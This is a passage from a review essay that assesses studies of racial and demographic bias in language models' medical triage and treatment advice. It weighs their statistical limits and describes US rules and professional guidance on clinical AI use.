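
But the test was too small to settle the question. In clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within two days, the tool underrated the urgency in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The odds ratio was 1.96 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53), so the true odds of under-triage for Black patients could be anywhere from about half to about seven and a half times those for white patients. In their exchange with the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues credit the tool with "resistance to sociodemographic biases", which is a stronger claim than these intervals support.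 The test could detect a large effect. When friends or family played down the symptoms, the odds that the advice shifted in borderline cases rose nearly twelvefold.

The racial comparison is also flawed because the prompt mentioned race only for Black patients. The test therefore compared "Black" with no label, not with "white".

The study drew attention for a different result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses about two conditions. The tool underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. It made no such error in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, so the rate across all six conditions is 17%.

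Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) of Macquarie University argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the exam-like format caused many of the errors. They gave each of five models the asthma case 25 times with four lettered options and 25 times with a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 forced choices and in all 25 free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the forced choices and in all 25 free-text answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across 17 cases, replacing the exam format with the kind of message a patient might type raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%.

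The reply also has limitations. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so the Macquarie team tested five other models, mainly on cases the team had written. Two of those models also graded the free-text answers to the patient-style messages. When the team used the original prompts, removing parts of the exam format improved some models' answers and worsened others'. The reply shows that the 52% figure depends heavily on format, but not how often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency in ordinary use.

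The same criticism applies to the finding on race. If the format can hide a model's recommendation of emergency care, it can also hide a racial difference in the model's advice. Two patients might both receive a C even though the explanation reassures one and warns the other. The pain audit also used fixed answers, so it has the same weakness.

In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) asked four older models to write free-text discharge instructions for 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV, changing only race or ethnicity. Tone, reading difficulty and frequently used words barely differed across racial and ethnic groups. But those measures would miss a change in the medical advice if it was equally polite and readable.

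### Models compared with trainees

Most of these studies compare a model with itself, but *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) compared GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro with people. It used a 2016 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, in which 222 medical students and residents rated the pain of a Black patient and a white patient, then judged statements about biological differences between the races. Deb and Rodman gave the models the same task and told them to answer as a trainee of a given age, sex and year of study.

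Neither the models' nor the trainees' pain ratings differed significantly by the patient's race. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. However, where false beliefs were more common, Black patients were less likely to receive a high pain rating.

Deb and Rodman conclude that this link holds for humans and models alike, but their data give that conclusion weak support. One of the estimates that separate GPT-4 from the trainees has an interval from 0.00 to about 1,313, so the trainees may account for most of the pattern. Both models are also long out of date. The study is still a useful reminder that a doctor may be as biased as the model, and that an average with no racial gap can hide a gap among raters who hold false beliefs.

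### When a model disagrees with itself

LLMs choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even if the prompt stays the same. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the rate of such changes the instability floor and provides a tool, FairMedAgent, for measuring it. A flip rate is hard to interpret without this number.

Suppose a model recommends a drug with probability p. Two identical runs disagree if only the first recommends it or only the second does. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the floor for disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

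Now suppose that the model recommends the drug with probability 0.30 for one group of patients and 0.40 for another:

- The floor for the first group is 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42.
- The floor for the second group is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48.
- The expected flip rate between the groups is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.46.

The two floors average 0.45. A treatment gap of ten percentage points raises the flip rate one percentage point above that average, because the increase equals the square of the gap (0.10² = 0.01).

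A high flip rate does not prove bias. An auditor who reports that the drug recommendation changed in 46% of cases when the patient's race changed will cause alarm, although nearly all of those changes would have occurred even if race had stayed the same. A flip rate within the floor, which is the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is repeated, does not prove fairness either. An auditor who measures only the second group's floor would find that 46% is below 48% and might declare the model fair, even though that group gets the drug a third more often than the first.

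The direction of the changes is much more informative. In 1,000 such cases, each run once per group, about 460 answers would differ. In 280 of them only the patient from the second group would get the drug, and in 180 only the patient from the first. Without a real difference, the split would be close to 230 each way, and chance would produce one this uneven less than once in 100,000 attempts. The standard test for this is McNemar's, which uses only the cases where the two answers differ. It can miss a model that favours one group in some cases and the other group elsewhere, because the effects cancel out.

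Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor on 16 invented cases, each with six yes-or-no decisions. It ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and neither size nor developer predicted which models were steadier. For their main model, the floor was 8.7% overall, but 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. They gave the model no criteria for the last decision, which may explain part of its high floor. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice eliminated disagreement in three of four models run locally, but not in one accessed through a commercial service.

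These figures make some earlier flip rates hard to interpret. Young and Matthews cite their earlier audit of emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers in five proprietary models. The lower end of that range is well within the floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues found in other models.

The argument also weakens one reassuring result from the pain audit, that changing the patient's identity altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt. A seven-point gap in treatment would raise the rate of changed answers by only that much. The audit's average differences and equivalence tests are better evidence of equal treatment because they account for the direction of the changes.

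Random variation between runs does not explain the group differences in the 2025 Mount Sinai study. Its researchers repeated 100 cases five times with all nine models and found no significant difference between repetitions on any of their four questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues correctly respond that totals can stay stable while individual answers flip often. For example, a model might recommend a scan in 30 of 100 cases on every run, but in a different 30 each time. However, the Mount Sinai results compare how often each group received a recommendation, and random flips would not consistently favour one group over many thousands of answers.

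### Which disagreements are real

The studies differ in many ways, and comparing their designs resolves some of the apparent conflicts between them. The 2025 Mount Sinai study first appeared as a smaller preprint by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, which had 500 cases and 432,000 responses.

| Study | Decision | How the prompt showed race | Compared with | Models | Result for race |
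|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zack and colleagues | Diagnosis and tests | Label | White patients | GPT-4 | Less advanced imaging for Black patients |
| Omar and colleagues | Urgency, tests, treatment, mental-health assessment | Label | No label | Nine models from 2024 or earlier | More urgent and invasive care for Black patients |
| Aljohani and colleagues | Urgency for children | Label | No label, with white patients also tested | Qwen2.5-7B | Black and white labels had similar effects |
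| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Urgency, as advice to the patient | "Black" or nothing | No label | ChatGPT Health | No significant effect, wide intervals |
| Young and Matthews | Pain rating and opioids | Label or name | White men | 17 models | Little difference, slightly favouring Black patients |

The pain audit and the Mount Sinai preprint both found that a "Black" label moved recommendations towards more care where it changed them at all. They differ in the size of the effect and in what they call it, with the audit reporting almost no racial difference and the preprint reporting significant bias in every model. The preprint compared Black patients with patients who had no label, so part of its figure may come from adding any label at all, as happened with Qwen2.5-7B.

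The pain audit also does not contradict the findings on housing, income, sexuality and gender identity, because it did not test those characteristics. Nor did it cover mental-health assessment, where the preprint found its most pronounced differences. Young and Matthews point to a 2026 emergency triage study by Jarrett and colleagues that fits both sets of results. In that study, psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

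The effect of a patient's identity probably also depends on the kind of decision. In the pain audit, medical details explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, which left little for identity to influence. A mental-health referral leaves more room for judgment, as did the ambiguous dizziness cases, where labels had the most effect.

The way a prompt conveys race can also change the result. The small shift towards Black patients in the pain audit was weaker when prompts used names instead of labels, which suggests that models respond partly to the word "Black" itself. Doctors' notes may reveal race through an address or a patient's way of speaking, but none of the studies in the table tested those cues.

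GPT-4's lower rate of imaging for Black patients conflicts in direction with the newer results. The model's age is a plausible reason, but nobody has shown this by giving those 19 cases to a current model. The results on urgency also conflict. Omar and colleagues found that GPT-5 assigned higher urgency to several marginalised groups, while ChatGPT Health, which ran on a small version of GPT-5 according to the study log, showed no significant effect of race. The ChatGPT Health intervals are wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction, so both results may be correct. Resolving this would require running the same emergency cases with "Black" and "white" labels, repeating them enough to estimate each rate, and testing which group receives the more urgent answer.

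## What researchers, medical bodies and regulators say about clinical use

Doctors and patients began using chatbots well before researchers could say how the models' answers differ between demographic groups. Roxana Daneshjou, the Stanford dermatologist who supervised the 2023 chatbot test, was already seeing patients who had asked a chatbot to diagnose their symptoms, according to the Associated Press report *Bombshell Stanford study finds ChatGPT and Google's Bard answer medical questions* (Burke and O'Brien, 2023). The debate is about how much evidence a hospital needs before it uses a model, and who should have to produce it.

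### Researchers who urged holding back

Omiye and colleagues concluded that the 2023 models were not ready for clinical use because all of them had repeated discredited ideas about race. A model learns from text without judging the quality of the research in it. The team feared that the errors would go unnoticed, since a doctor who has missed the latest guidance, or who holds the same false belief, has little reason to doubt the answer. Developers had begun to partner with electronic health record companies, which would put the models in front of doctors during ordinary work. At a minimum, the team wanted larger quantitative studies before widespread deployment.

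They also wrote that the models needed more adjustment to "fully eradicate" race-based content. No test can confirm that a model meets that standard, and ruling out a failure rate of even 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive answers without such content. Jenna Lester similarly told the Associated Press, "We shouldn't be willing to accept any amount of bias". Eliminating bias is a reasonable aim, but a hospital deciding whether to use a tool needs a tolerable error rate, and the researchers did not propose one.

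### Replies from developers and hospitals

OpenAI and Google told the Associated Press that they were working to reduce bias and guiding their chatbots to tell users that a chatbot is no substitute for a medical professional. Google added that people should "refrain from relying on Bard for medical advice". The AP's reporters, Burke and O'Brien, quote no reply from Anthropic. Such a warning does little about the Stanford team's concern, because a doctor who doesn't know that a formula is out of date won't learn this from it. It is also harder for OpenAI to rely on the warning now that it offers ChatGPT Health.

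Developers have since published tests of their models' health answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. It measures how good the replies are, but not whether they change with the patient's race. EquityMedQA, which Google researchers released in 2024, comes closer to testing this, with seven sets of questions meant to expose bias in medical answers.

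Some doctors thought the 2023 test was unrealistic. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who had helped to test GPT-4 on difficult diagnoses, said that "no one in their right mind" in medicine would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function. But when Chang and colleagues later asked clinicians and engineers to write realistic prompts, their prompts included a kidney calculation. Rodman was not arguing for wider use, and he hoped that nobody was relying on language models for fair decisions about race and gender. In the Boston tests, GPT-4 included the correct diagnosis among its suggestions 64% of the time and ranked it first 39% of the time. The Boston team called it a "promising adjunct" and asked for research into its biases.

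John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, wanted independent testing of commercial products and said that Mayo would give models to clinicians only after controlled tests. He also distinguished chatbots trained on the internet from models trained on medical literature, such as Google's Med-PaLM. Medical training does not guarantee reliable answers, however. The race-based kidney equations came from the medical literature, and MedGemma's triage answers still varied in Aljohani and colleagues' tests despite its medical training. Halamka's call for independent testing applies to both kinds of model.

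### What professional bodies ask for

The large medical organisations accept clinical use on conditions, but they differ on who is responsible for meeting them. In January 2024 the World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. The guidance recommends that governments require independent audits once a model is widely used, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

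The American College of Physicians said in a 2024 policy paper that AI should support doctors' judgement, not replace it, and that the people who build and deploy it should make sure it reduces health disparities. The American Medical Association has focused on liability, which its policy says should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. For a commercial LLM, that will often be the developer.

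In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance that asks hospitals themselves to assess their AI tools for risk and bias and to keep monitoring them after adoption. It issued the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies.

All of this was advice. The World Health Organization cannot compel governments, the two physicians' associations have no power over developers, and the Joint Commission made its guidance voluntary.

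### The US rule on decision support tools

American hospitals do face one binding rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a provision about "patient care decision support tools". The definition, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), takes in any tool, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. An LLM falls under it, and so does a paper flowchart. The provision, 45 CFR 92.210, creates three duties:

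- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. This has applied since July 2024.
- It must make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This has applied since May 2025.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. This also dates from May 2025.

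The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained "reasonable efforts" in a letter to health organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), but prescribed no fixed steps. To identify risky tools, a hospital might read published research, consult a registry of AI tools or ask vendors what inputs their products use. To reduce the risk, it could train staff, let them override the tool, audit the tool's performance in real use or tell patients about it. The office would judge each case separately and expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It would also consider whether the hospital had any warning of the problem, used the tool as the developer intended and had a process for evaluating tools.

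The office gives the race-adjusted kidney formula as one example. A hospital that still uses it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as "Black" don't miss specialist referrals or transplant places they would have received if recorded as "non-Black". The simplest remedy is to adopt the equation without race. The office also warned that it may scrutinize the use of race as an input more closely than the use of age, which more often has a clinical purpose.

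For tools not yet in use, the office suggested checking whether the output varies with the tool's measurement of race or another protected characteristic. This is effectively a label-swap test, and a hospital that ran one would face the same problems researchers have faced, including how to tell a real difference from a model's ordinary inconsistency.

The rule's duties to identify and reduce risk apply to tools with an input that measures race, such as a kidney calculator with a box for race. An LLM has no such box, but it may read "Black woman" in a doctor's note or infer a patient's race from her name. The wording leaves open whether free text of this kind brings a model under these duties, although the general ban on discrimination applies either way. The rule also covers only tools that health organisations use, so it does not protect a person who consults ChatGPT Health at home. The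 National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* calls the ban a strong step but points out that many tools used in health care fall outside the rule's definition.

The protected groups also match the evidence poorly, since it points to larger effects for housing, income and gender identity than for race. Section 1557 does not protect people on the basis of housing or income. Gender identity was included until October 2025, when a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover it (Federal Register, 2026). The court did not list the provision on decision support tools among those parts, but it also declared that HHS had exceeded its authority by reading the law this way. The rule therefore gives its clearest protection on race, and little or none to homeless and transgender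 patients.

### Whether the government will enforce it

The wording of 92.210 was unchanged in mid-July 2026, and HHS confirmed in June that the parts of the rule the court left alone remain in force. HHS's enforcement plans are less certain. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology told its members that the department's intentions had become less clear because it had removed several online compliance resources and was undergoing a large reorganisation.

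On July 23, 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A policy has a disparate impact when it treats everyone the same on paper but harms one group more. EducationCounsel (2026) notes that a disparity alone never violated the old regulation. The policy also had to lack a legitimate purpose, or there had to be an equally effective alternative with less disparity. HHS will now act under Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

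According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, the change affects only Title VI. But section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and HHS's regulation uses Title VI's enforcement procedures, so the change could weaken section 1557 in practice. The requirement of intent matters for LLMs because a hospital that buys a model and later learns that it recommends fewer scans for Black patients did not intend that result. The duties to identify and reduce risk do not mention intent, so they may be the most useful part of the rule for this problem, if HHS enforces them.

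HHS still enforces section 1557. In September 2026, it announced that Duke University's medical school had violated both section 1557 and Title VI (HHS, 2026). That case was about student admissions, not software.

### The case for faster use

Supporters of faster adoption compare models with the care that patients get now, including the undertreatment of Black patients' pain, which is Deb and Rodman's starting point. The problem extends beyond pain. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a study of 808 women eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Black women had about half the odds of reporting that they took one (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.78). Doctors' decisions may not account for the whole gap, since cost and access also affect who takes a drug. But if care is already unequal, waiting for a perfect model can also harm patients.

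A model is also easier to test than a doctor, who would recognize by the second case that only the patient's demographic label had changed. A developer that finds a fault in a model can correct it for every user at once.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested how an LLM affects doctors' decisions about patients of different groups. They recruited 50 US physicians and showed each a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, who both read the same script. The physicians did not know that the patient varied. They answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after getting help from GPT-4. On the first two questions the help was a reply that the researchers had prepared, and on the other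 two the physicians questioned the chatbot themselves. Their average scores were:

| | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's help | 47% | 63% |
| After GPT-4's help | 65% | 80% |

Both groups of physicians improved by 18 percentage points. Much of the gain came from the first question, which only 12% of them initially got right. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but most had chosen an urgent stress test within two to three days.

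Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved physicians' accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. The accuracy gain is well supported for this case, but part of it may come from taking a second look, since no group of physicians reconsidered their answers without the chatbot. GPT-4 also had the advantage of a written summary that identified a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, which the physicians had to spot themselves and some missed.

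The conclusion about bias is weaker. With 25 physicians in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference in how much they improved. It varied race and sex together, so it cannot separate their effects. The initial 16-point gap was still 15 points at the end. Physicians did better with the Black woman, which was unexpected because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because they were being watched, or that bias among doctors is not consistent.

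The trial's most important limit is that GPT-4's suggestions stayed the same whatever race or gender the researchers stated, which they checked repeatedly. The trial therefore shows that even-handed advice helps doctors about equally with both patients. It could not show what happens when the advice is biased, which is the question label-swap studies raise. The cardiology review that also covers the trial describes AI's role in reducing physician bias as still uncertain.

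### Scale and deference

A biased program can affect millions of patients, far more than a biased doctor can. In 2019 researchers found that an algorithm at a large American hospital systematically favoured white patients over Black ones, and Burke and O'Brien report that it was predicting the health care needs of 70 million people. Wide use also makes a fault more worth finding, and one correction can help everybody, but only if somebody looks for the fault and the correction lasts. When Goh and colleagues gave their chest pain case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, its answers were worse than in 2023, and it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. A hospital that had approved the tool based on the 2023 answers would not have known about this decline unless it had tested the tool again.

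Doctors may also defer to a model, and the Goh trial is evidence that they will change their minds on its advice. The physicians who moved to the right answer in 2023 might have moved to the wrong one in 2024. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a separate trial in which physicians evidently did not just copy the model. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians with access did not follow the model more closely, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions.

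With either pattern, a doctor's review is not a dependable safeguard against bias. A doctor who accepts most of the model's advice will accept some that is biased, and one who trusts first impressions may keep any prejudice they contain. A doctor who sees one patient at a time also cannot tell what the model would have recommended for a patient of another race.

### Who has to produce the evidence

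Omiye and colleagues wanted the studies done before widespread deployment. The federal rule lets a hospital start using a tool and requires the hospital to keep looking for problems. That leaves most of the work to the hospital, which usually knows less about the model than the company that built it.

A recent change may widen that gap. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, a short commentary by a physician who runs a health AI company, reports that HHS has finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes 14 certification criteria for health software. Developers of predictive AI tools will no longer have to supply a model card, a standard summary of information about the tool. HHS expects the rule to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs. Epic, a large health records vendor, has promised to keep publishing such documentation voluntarily, but smaller companies need not.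 Hospitals can still ask vendors about their tools' inputs, as the civil rights office had advised, but they may have less power to get an answer.

Running the tests in-house takes a lot of work. Suppose a model recommends a scan for about 30% of patients. To measure the gap between two racial groups to within five percentage points, a hospital would need around 650 cases, each run once per group, if the answers vary independently between runs. That covers only one decision and one pair of groups, and the hospital would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model. A university hospital could manage this, but a rural clinic probably could not.

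*The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava et al., 2025) uses a simulation to show how hard it is to interpret and comply with the federal rule, and proposes a standard guide for different kinds of health systems. Health organisations have asked HHS to help them evaluate AI tools and govern their use, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). Shared testing would suit this problem well, since thousands of hospitals are likely to buy the same few models. Each hospital would still have to check its own version and settings, as the pain audit's results for Gemma suggest.
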